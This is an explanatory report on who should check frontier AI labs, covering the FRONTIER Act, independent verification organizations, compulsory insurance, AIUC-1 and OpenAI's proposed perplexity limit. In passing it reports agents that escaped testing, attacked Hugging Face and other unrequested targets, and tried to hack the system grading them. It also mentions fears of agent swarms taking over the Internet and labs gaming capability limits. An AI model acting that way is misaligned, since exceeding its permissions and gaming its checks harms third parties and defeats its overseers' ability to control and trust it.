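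The Commission's main legal difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and neither lab intended its agents to break into other companies. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, the Act would largely not cover a lab's own testing, even though the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on unreleased OpenAI models.

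## Who should check the labs

When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI denied it, and nobody independent had enough access to determine who was right. Lawmakers and researchers have since proposed several kinds of outside checker. The proposals differ mainly in who chooses the checker, who pays, and who loses money if the checker is wrong.

In a compliance audit, the checker decides whether the lab did what its framework promised, while in an adequacy assessment, the checker decides whether the framework would keep the risk acceptably low if the lab followed it. A lab that promises to test each model for ten hours, and does so, passes a compliance audit, though ten hours may be far too little.

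Compliance is much easier to judge than adequacy, because the checker can compare records with a text. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares checking compliance to glancing at a student's essay to see whether it answers the question. Judging adequacy is more like working out whether the essay's argument is sound. Inspectors in American meat plants could judge only compliance. Adequacy may be even harder to judge for AI, because evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want and experts disagree about the main risks, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

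### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. It replaced a much longer draft that more than 200 state legislators had opposed because it would have overridden state laws on AI development. As introduced, the bill covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it sorts them by size.

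| Developer | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | None, but it must publish model reports and report serious incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly compliance audit, and an adequacy assessment at least every six months |

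A developer must pass both the spending and revenue thresholds to count as large or very large. King, who supports the bill, points out that a research company could therefore spend well over $10 billion before earning anything and escape the adequacy assessment. The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if better methods let developers train dangerous models with less computing power. King wants Congress to fix both problems.

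The compliance auditor needs proven competence but not a license. Neither the auditor nor the lab may have a financial interest in the other, and the lab may not make the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor sees unredacted records and reports any material departure from the framework. The lab then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

A very large AI developer must hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by government, to assess whether its safety measures are adequate. The IVO finds them acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk," given how likely and how large each is.

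Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. On the simplest reading of the test, the model passes because the expected damage is only $10 billion. If the chance is 6 percent, the expected damage is $60 billion and the model fails. Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart today, so two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A lab could also improve its result by arguing for a higher estimate of the benefits.

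Each assessment would go through these steps:

1. The IVO sends its report to the lab and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the lab cannot withhold a bad one.
2. Within 14 days, the lab tells the IVO what it will do about the recommended corrections.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab sends the department a summary that includes the opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

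An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A lab that defied the order would owe up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke it could go to prison.

Outside an emergency, the bill is weaker. A lab would owe up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or withholding a report, but not for getting a poor assessment. The department could write rules that make some corrections mandatory, so much would depend on those rules. Still, a lab that refused to hire an IVO could owe $365 million a year, more than a fifth of the average annual revenue of a company just over the $5 billion threshold. That makes the bill far closer to binding than California's SB 53.

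To get a license, an IVO would have to disclose its funding, submit a plan of its methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The department would have to revoke the license if:

- the plan is materially misleading, or the IVO seriously departs from it
- a change compromises the IVO's independence
- new technology makes its methods obsolete
- models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the lab failed to fix it
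- it breaks its other duties under the act

The bill itself bans payment by result for compliance auditors, but it leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the department.

The bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risks. It doesn't define "new," so it is unclear whether Illinois could go ahead with the audits it has scheduled for 2028. Representative Scott Peters, one of the bill's sponsors, defended uniform rules as better than "a fifty-state patchwork," according to Rep. Obernolte's office. But if the department licensed weak IVOs, states could not require better ones.

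LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on July 23. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that no AI bill that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

OpenAI supports "parts of" the bill, its first endorsement of a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A week earlier, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), asked Congress for mandatory safety rules aimed at the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems. Those rules would bind OpenAI itself, as would what it requested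 from California in August. But because it has endorsed only parts of the bill, OpenAI can still oppose the parts that would burden it most.

### Connecticut's pilot and California's SB 813

Two states have already passed IVO laws. Connecticut's, from spring 2026, creates a pilot program in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. According to law professor Weil's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), a certified company could use its certificate to help defend itself in court, though it would not be fully protected.

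The California legislature passed SB 813, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 9, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), although Weil had written in July that the bill had failed. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, as the source of the bill. Weil criticized a version that would have shielded developers from injury lawsuits if they met an approved private body's standards.

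The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The California State Senate describes it as a voluntary framework in which the state's Government Operations Agency sets requirements for IVOs, including their expertise. Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, the same day he signed this law. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

SB 813 doesn't require labs to use California's independent verification organizations, so it will matter only if someone the labs depend on asks for an assessment. Underwriters Laboratories also started with a voluntary mark, but insurers wanted products to carry it.

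Connecticut gives companies a more immediate reason to get certified, because certification helps them in court. But a certificate may protect its holder even if it is inaccurate, as Moody's manuals could for trustees who cited them in court. Weil argues that a full liability shield would be worse, because developers would do only what earned the shield and would have no reason to take other cost-effective steps to reduce risk.

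### The case for competing private checkers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2023. The government would set goals and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best way to meet those goals. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a similar system and compared it to bank supervision.

The best argument for licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs) is that AI changes faster than legislatures can write rules. A test written into law in 2026 may be useless in 2028, while an IVO can change its methods at once and risks its license if it doesn't. Private bodies can also pay enough to attract engineers from AI companies, which governments find difficult. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, expects a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" to work better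 than trying to write perfect rules.

Weil objects that the labs would choose and pay the IVOs, so they could shop for a lenient one, as issuers of mortgage securities shopped for ratings. Competition among IVOs would then make the checks worse. Supporters answer that the government can revoke the licenses of lenient IVOs. Weil replies that an agency would need much of the expertise the government lacks to spot them, and that lack was the reason for using private checkers.

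That reply is strong but slightly overstated. OSHA has supervised private testing laboratories without testing every product itself, and checking a sample of an IVO's work takes fewer experts than doing all of it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, but the department would still need enough expertise to know when to doubt those findings.

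### UL or the rating agencies

Supporters of private checkers cite UL, and critics cite the credit rating agencies. Both UL and the agencies charged fees to the companies they judged, so the fees alone cannot explain why their records differ.

| Checker | Who picks it | Who pays | Who loses money if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL before 1917 | Insurers decided whose tests to trust | Insurers and some manufacturers | Insurers, who paid for fires |
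| Rating agency for a mortgage security | The issuer | The issuer | Mostly investors |
| IVO under the FRONTIER Act | The lab, from a licensed list | The lab | The lab and the people harmed |
| Liability insurer under Weil's plan | The lab | The lab | The insurer, up to the policy limit |
| Government tester | The law | Taxpayers, or the labs through a fee | The public |

Weil thinks UL remained effective after manufacturers began paying for its tests because the people who buy a lamp are usually the ones it would injure, so they want a strict test. A rogue AI model might instead attack a company that neither developed nor used it. This explanation seems right for frontier AI, but it overstates the role of lamp buyers, because insurers and inspectors also demanded the UL label.

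An IVO would resemble a rating agency in other ways. UL had thousands of customers and could afford to lose one. If six labs were large enough to need an IVO and three IVOs shared them equally, an IVO would lose half its income if one of its labs left. Fires also exposed UL's mistakes quickly, while an IVO could approve inadequate safeguards for years before anything went wrong.

The FRONTIER Act would also protect IVOs from most lawsuits. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless the IVO's willful misconduct led to death or serious injury. If a model destroyed $20 billion in property without hurting anyone, the owners could not sue the IVO even for willful misconduct. Few firms would assess a frontier lab if one mistake could bankrupt them, and the rating agencies withdrew their ratings from certain filings when Congress made them liable.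 But under this protection, a careless IVO would risk only its license and its reputation.

The comparison with rating agencies is unfair in one respect. From 2006 the law barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings, while the Commerce Department could judge an IVO's methods and would have to revoke its license if they were bad.

An opinion article in Fortune cites aircraft approval, drug trials and financial audits as other precedents in support of IVOs. Government agencies approve aircraft and drugs, so those two examples support a public regulator better than they support IVOs. Financial auditing is a closer match, because a company hires and pays a private firm to check its accounts.

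After Enron collapsed, Congress required a committee of independent directors to choose a public company's auditor and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. The board's inspectors still reported that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023. The board picks riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Auditors should still have an easier job than IVOs, because accountants have had a century to agree on what correct accounts look like.

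Congress could also have the Commerce Department assign an independent verification organization (IVO) to each lab for a set fee, instead of letting labs choose their own. The lab would still pay, but it could not reward a lenient IVO with more work. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar system, in which a board would assign rating agencies to new mortgage-type securities, but the final Dodd-Frank Act only ordered a study, and the SEC never adopted the idea.

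### Compulsory insurance

Weil would instead require labs to carry liability insurance and let the insurers do the checking. An insurer could hire the same experts as an IVO, charge more for a poorly run lab and make coverage depend on fixing particular faults. An insurer that judged a lab too leniently would have to pay the resulting claims. American car insurers fund a research institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, partly because they pay for the injuries.

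The lab would still pick and pay the insurer, but a lenient insurer would risk its own money. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, neither of which requires expert judgment about AI models.

Insurance works much less well for rare, very large losses. Suppose a lab has $1 billion of coverage, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer would pay at most $1 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 million a year. A safeguard that cost $100 million a year and halved the risk would prevent $500 million in expected damage each year but save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer would have little financial reason to ask for it.

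Weil concedes that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor in such cases, and suggests several additions. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. Every frontier lab could owe a share of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them causes, and courts could award extra damages after a near miss. Weil also argues that the measures that prevent ordinary losses, such as containing models during tests, mostly reduce catastrophic risk too. That seems right for escapes like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, but it is less convincing for biological weapons, where there may be no small accidents to learn from.

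Supporters of insurance cite nuclear power most often as a precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 led insurers to form pools and cover reactors that had never melted down, which shows that they will sell insurance without a record of losses. In 2024 each American reactor site had to carry $500 million of private coverage, and cost-sharing among reactor owners would raise the total to about $16 billion.

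The nuclear record can't show that insurers priced the worst accidents correctly, because the insurance pools have never had to pay for one. Three Mile Island, the most expensive American accident, cost them roughly $71 million. The Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, which is well over $100 billion and many times what the American system would collect. Federal regulation has also contributed to the industry's safety record.

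Christian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws on the nuclear precedent to propose that labs be strictly liable for AI catastrophes up to a limit and required to insure that liability. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness. Trout expects insurers to study how accidents could happen, monitor the labs and lobby for stricter regulation, because they could not wait to learn from claims. The paper presents insurance as a complement to regulation, not a substitute.

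Cyber insurers have had to handle both common and catastrophic losses. When ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, they raised prices, and many refused customers that did not require a second proof of identity at login. Insurers have also tried to limit their coverage of attacks that could hit many customers at once. After the NotPetya malware spread worldwide in 2017, property insurers refused to pay a claim of about $1.4 billion from the drug company Merck, calling the attack an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023. That year Lloyd's of London began requiring its cyber policies to exclude some losses from attacks backed by governments.

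A law that made AI insurance compulsory would therefore have to limit such exclusions, and insurers might then decline to sell the policies. Weil proposes a public backstop like the one for terrorism, where the government shares extreme losses and the law caps total payouts at $100 billion a year. The public would then carry part of the loss again, and insurers would have less reason to be strict.

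### AIUC-1, a standard written by an insurance startup

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched publicly in July 2025, is trying to repeat UL's early history with AI agents. It wrote a standard called AIUC-1 and arranges insurance for agents that meet it. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society. To get certified, a company must pass an outside audit and let testers try to make its agent misbehave, for example by leaking customers' data or inventing a refund policy. AIUC revises the standard every quarter.

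AIUC offered coverage of up to $50 million when it launched. In early 2026, the voice technology company ElevenLabs was among the first to get a policy tied to the certification. Established insurers also sell narrower products. Weil notes that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and that underwriters at Lloyd's back policies for losses from chatbot errors.

AIUC has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need both certification and insurance. Trout, who makes one of the main arguments for compulsory insurance, works at AIUC, which would probably gain customers if insurance became compulsory. This is a reason to examine the argument closely, but not to dismiss it. UL's sponsors also had a financial interest, which made them want accurate tests. Whether the same is true of AIUC depends on how much of each loss it carries itself. A firm that passes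 the risk to other insurers and keeps a commission has less reason to be strict.

AIUC-1 is much better suited to ordinary business mistakes than to the dangers that the labs' safety frameworks address. The $1 billion in damage that counts as catastrophic under SB 53 is twenty times AIUC's largest advertised policy. Insurers should learn quickly from frequent small claims about faulty customer service agents, but they will learn little from those claims about whether a new model could help someone build a weapon.

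### Access to the lab's evidence

An honest checker does little good if it sees only what the lab wants to show. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, and many coauthors argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders cannot judge a lab's safety claims from public documents, because many important details are confidential for good reasons. Auditors therefore need secure access to the lab's internal evidence.

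Brundage and coauthors propose grading audits on four assurance levels, so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. An audit at the lowest level covers a limited period and relies partly on what the company provides. The highest level involves continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Brundage and coauthors recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

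The FRONTIER Act adopts part of this idea by giving auditors and IVOs access to staff, systems and unredacted records. A lab could still require compliance auditors to read documents on its premises and restrict their notes. These limits protect trade secrets and reduce the risk of leaks, but they make it harder for anyone to verify the auditors' work later.

Access also depends on the lab having kept good records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight starts too late without records made at the time of the events. California alleges that OpenAI missed the Hugging Face attack until the victim reported it. If so, an auditor relying on the company's own incident reports would also have missed it until then.

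### Direct government testing

A government agency could also test the models itself. In the United States, a natural candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that develops ways to evaluate advanced AI. In June 2026, OpenAI planned to urge President Trump to assign CAISI the model evaluations called for in an executive order, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Lehane said the agency had the "sophisticated testing" needed and that OpenAI and Anthropic had already shared information with it.

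The main advantage of government testing is that labs could not choose or replace their testers, just as a nuclear plant cannot replace its federal inspectors with friendlier ones. Government testers could also use classified knowledge about weapons that no private firm should have.

The main weakness of having a public agency check the labs is that it may lack the money, staff or political support to do the job well. OSHA's treatment of rival testing laboratories shows how long an agency can neglect a problem. King points out that CAISI has no legal power to regulate, and thinks it should supply trusted testing methods and leave licensing and enforcement to other officials.

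Private checking would still depend on public expertise, because someone has to evaluate the checkers. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI through 2029 and given it a role in supervising IVOs, but the bill's sponsors left out those provisions. King still wants Congress to invest heavily in the agency. The case for doing so is strong under any of these proposals, because an official who cannot test a model has to rely on the IVO's findings.

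## Whether the historical cases support lab-written AI standards

Anyone checking an AI lab needs a standard to check it against, and the labs have written most of the existing ones. Some lab leaders think labs should write and test safety rules first, competitors should copy what works, and legislators should then make it compulsory. This argument from precedent assumes that AI can follow the path that electrical codes and food safety plans took.

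Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the argument most fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In what he calls a "Race to the Top," a company shows by example that a responsible practice is possible, and "market-like forces" push competitors to copy it. Hiring is one such force. Amodei asks people who joined Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice after a few recruits do so. The essay then proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the labs, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and a slower pace for the whole field. Anthropic has taken some first steps on its own, which Amodei hopes to "formalize over time."

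One goal of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is to serve as a template for policymakers, according to *Measuring Agent Capabilities and Anthropic's RSP* (2025), a set of notes on the policy. This has worked to some extent, since California now requires the largest labs to have a safety framework.

The fullest rejection is Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but thinks that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them whenever they get in its way. He also considers it a mistake to let an industry shape its own regulation, even when its leaders mean well, and writes that "we know from history exactly how that will turn out."

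History is more divided than that. The argument from precedent depends on five claims, and the older cases support some of them much better than others:

1. The people who build a technology know best how to make it safe.
2. Harm is frequent enough to show whether a standard works.
3. Someone outside the labs can penalize a lab that refuses the standard.
4. The authors will give up control of the standard before it becomes law.
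5. The standard can change as fast as the technology does.

### What the builders know

Pillsbury's food safety method is good evidence for letting firms write their own standards. The company understood its production line, and regulators had nothing better to offer. AI labs have a similar advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that slowing down to study the models of 2023 would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight." Few outsiders have full access to these models, so the labs usually learn about them first.

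Pillsbury knew which bacteria it was fighting and what temperature killed them, but no lab knows its next model that well. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who expects new capabilities soon and says "we may not be testing for them today." Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded AI safety research, described capability evaluations, which safety frameworks depend on, as "not on track" for the role people expect them to play.

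People who don't build a technology can also be experts on it, and can be more disinterested than its builders. William Merrill tested switches for insurers but did not make them. The German banks were experts on their own borrowers, but they still reported lower risks when that saved them money.

Defenders of lab-written standards can reply that outsiders know even less, and that a rule may never arrive if everyone waits for a neutral expert. That is a good argument for letting labs choose the methods, since a lab is probably the best author of a test for whether its model can help someone make a pathogen. But how much risk the public should accept is not an engineering question. The private standard for grain elevators was weakest where strictness would have cost the operators money. The older cases support letting labs draft the tests while someone else sets the risk limits.

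### How often failures show up

Fire insurers could learn from Underwriters Laboratories' mistakes because buildings burned every week. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, and a clean record proves little about a standard's safety. Suppose five labs follow the same standard for four years without a catastrophe. If the standard left each lab with a 1 percent chance of causing one each year, the chance of a clean record would be 82 percent. With a 0.1 percent chance, it would be 98 percent. Nobody could tell from the record which standard the labs had used, although one carries ten times the annual risk of the other.

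The best reply is that near misses can substitute for disasters. Nuclear operators learn from worn components long before a reactor melts down. Amodei treats the attack on Hugging Face as a near miss. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to and tried to hack the system that graded their work. They hurt no one and did little economic damage, but Amodei argues that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He urges every lab to act as if the incident had been its own.

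Learning from failures works for some dangers. Agents escape from tests often enough that labs can see whether better containment reduces escapes. It works much less well for biological weapons, where the first visible failure could be an attack. Near misses also happen inside the labs, which may not notice them or may prefer not to report them. And the warning may come late. Electrical inspectors had decades to improve their code, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the whole Internet with a network of hijacked computers.

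### Penalties for a lab that refuses

Card companies and insurers could make refusal expensive, but the newest industry-wide commitment on AI has no such enforcer. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Nvidia could in principle act as a gatekeeper, since many labs train on its chips, but it would lose a sale each time it turned a lab away.

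Amodei answers that recruits and customers, and perhaps investors, can do some of the punishing. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on November 30 Anthropic announced it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), so investors do not always punish caution. One morning's trading is weak evidence, however, and the chemical industry's experience points the other way. Members of Responsible Care also cared about their reputation, but they improved more slowly than companies outside the program.

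Karpf focuses on the evaluators Anthropic has invited to work inside the company, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, and that this kind of monitoring doesn't work otherwise. That is slightly overstated, because insurers and card companies enforced private rules without a government order. But they could impose their own penalties, which Anthropic's evaluators can't do. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says Anthropic could revoke any authority held over it by METR, the nonprofit Amodei names as a possible evaluator.

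Pay also weakens evaluators' independence. Karpf says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there, and one who earns as much will probably depend on the same funders as Anthropic.

Karpf expects the result to resemble Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The comparison is useful, but it supports a narrower point than his. Federal law already required Enron to have an audit, so the failure shows the danger of letting a company choose and pay its own auditor, which a legal mandate alone would not remove. Describing Amodei as asking for self-regulation is also slightly unfair, because both of his essays ask governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier lab.

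### Whether the labs would give up control

Netscape handed over SSL and Google handed over QUIC, and the engineers who received them changed both. One good reason for a lab to hand over a safety rule is that following it alone puts the lab at a disadvantage, which a shared rule removes. Anthropic's conduct fits this reasoning. Parekh, citing a Reuters report, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help improve the next one, while Anthropic's own rule requires 14. This weakens Karpf's charge that Amodei wants the government to mandate only what Anthropic already does.

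A lab that gave an outside body real control over its safety framework would sacrifice much more than Netscape did. The IETF altered some details of Netscape's encryption protocol, while the outside body could stop a lab from releasing its most valuable product. Embedded evaluators do not have that control. Their job is to report whether a lab is keeping its commitments, and the lab still writes the commitments.

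The older cases also don't fully support the argument. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the card companies and the rating agencies all kept control of their work after governments made it compulsory, so legislators who want control to pass to someone else will probably have to require it.

### Keeping up with the technology

Private bodies often revise their rules faster than governments do, but those that work by consensus, such as the IETF, can take years, largely because they have to answer objections. Anthropic could publish five versions of its framework in 2026 because it needed nobody's consent. The argument from precedent therefore combines two conflicting goals, fast revision and shared control, because a lab that shares control of its standard will lose some of its speed in revising it.

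Revising a rule quickly can also weaken it, as when Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before first applying it. One solution would be to let a lab strengthen its safeguards at once but require outside consent to relax them. The Basel rules on trading losses came fairly close to this, since a bank needed its supervisor's approval for its risk model and could not change the multiplier.

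### Agreement among a few competitors

A lamp maker that ignored UL's safety standards endangered its own customers and gained little over its competitors. A lab that ignores a limit on the pace of AI development, however, could overtake every lab that observes it. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its promise to pause. With perhaps half a dozen leading labs, a single refusal can undo the agreement. Having so few labs makes an agreement easier to negotiate, as it did for the five card companies that agreed on PCI DSS, but it also makes the agreement look more like a cartel.

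Amodei's September essay conceded that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably, according to Karpf. Within a week, on September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that the plaintiffs claim the leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

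American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but competitors may independently make the same choice, so the subscribers will have to show that the leaders agreed on something. Public statements in favor of an idea are fairly weak evidence of an agreement.

An agreement among AI labs to slow development would probably carry more antitrust risk than an agreement on how to test models, because slower improvement limits what customers can buy. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against it and rejected any defense that treats competition itself as the harm.

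For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies might use an exemption to cover deals that have little to do with safety. With guidance, labs would know which conversations a regulator is unlikely to challenge, but private parties could still sue, as the chatbot subscribers did.

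Competitors may lobby the government together, a right that the steel companies relied on in the plastic conduit case. The labs can jointly ask Congress for a speed limit with much less legal risk than if they agreed on one themselves. For this kind of rule, the law may have to come before the industry standard, the reverse of the order described in the argument from precedent.

### OpenAI's proposed limit and Anthropic's reply

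In November 2026 OpenAI started a test of the argument by proposing a limit that all the labs could share. Its measure, perplexity, covers only the first of the two main stages in which large AI models learn. In that stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Perplexity does not cover reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for solving problems, writing code and behaving as its developers want.

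To calculate perplexity, a tester takes a text the model has not seen and records the probability the model gave to each word that came next. If the model gave every correct next word a one-in-four chance, it scores 4, as though it were always choosing among four equally likely words. When the chances vary, the tester uses their geometric mean, so a one-in-two chance followed by a one-in-eight chance also gives 4. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of the score, about 1.39 for a score of 4, which they call log-perplexity or pretraining loss.

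Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on text from the company's own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The test set was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the faster decline comes from how OpenAI measured it, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

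Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2. He proposed that developers promise not to cross "common limits," based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called on November 30 for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that labs would have to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

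Comparing labs is hard because models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and labs split words differently. Two models might both give the word "standardize" a one-in-sixteen chance. The first treats it as one token and scores 16. The second splits it into two tokens, gives each a one-in-four chance and scores 4, although its prediction is no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit. Testers could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens and using the same text for every lab.

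Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but he also described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit, the first being that it ignores reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the scores of four OpenAI models on an overall measure of capability that Anthropic uses. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss.

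| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that a lab could easily game the measure by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 2, and its developer trains it to give a one-in-a-million chance to one word in every hundred. Its log-perplexity rises from 0.69 to 0.82, which hides about ten months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate. If the developer picked words with easy substitutes, users might hardly notice. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026)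 describes a cruder example, a capable model that never uses the letter Z and therefore has infinite perplexity.

Third, Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

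### How the proposal fares

The exchange supports the claim that builders know the most, at least at first. Only the two labs had these numbers, and Pachocki himself listed several of the measure's weaknesses. But Davidmanheim raised the token problem almost immediately, and Larsen and colleagues raised the problem of gaming before Kaplan did. Once OpenAI had published its data, outsiders could improve the proposal too.

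A lab can calculate perplexity for every model without waiting for anything to go wrong, which is an advantage over most safety measures. The score shows whether a lab has crossed the limit, but not whether the limit is in the right place. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. The limit could be far too high, and nobody would know until a model below it did something dangerous.

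A lab that crossed the limit would face no penalty. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki's post does not name anyone to judge compliance. They think competent auditors could catch crude tricks by reading a lab's training code and data. But they expect disagreement over what counts as gaming the limit, for example when a company changes how it splits text into tokens.

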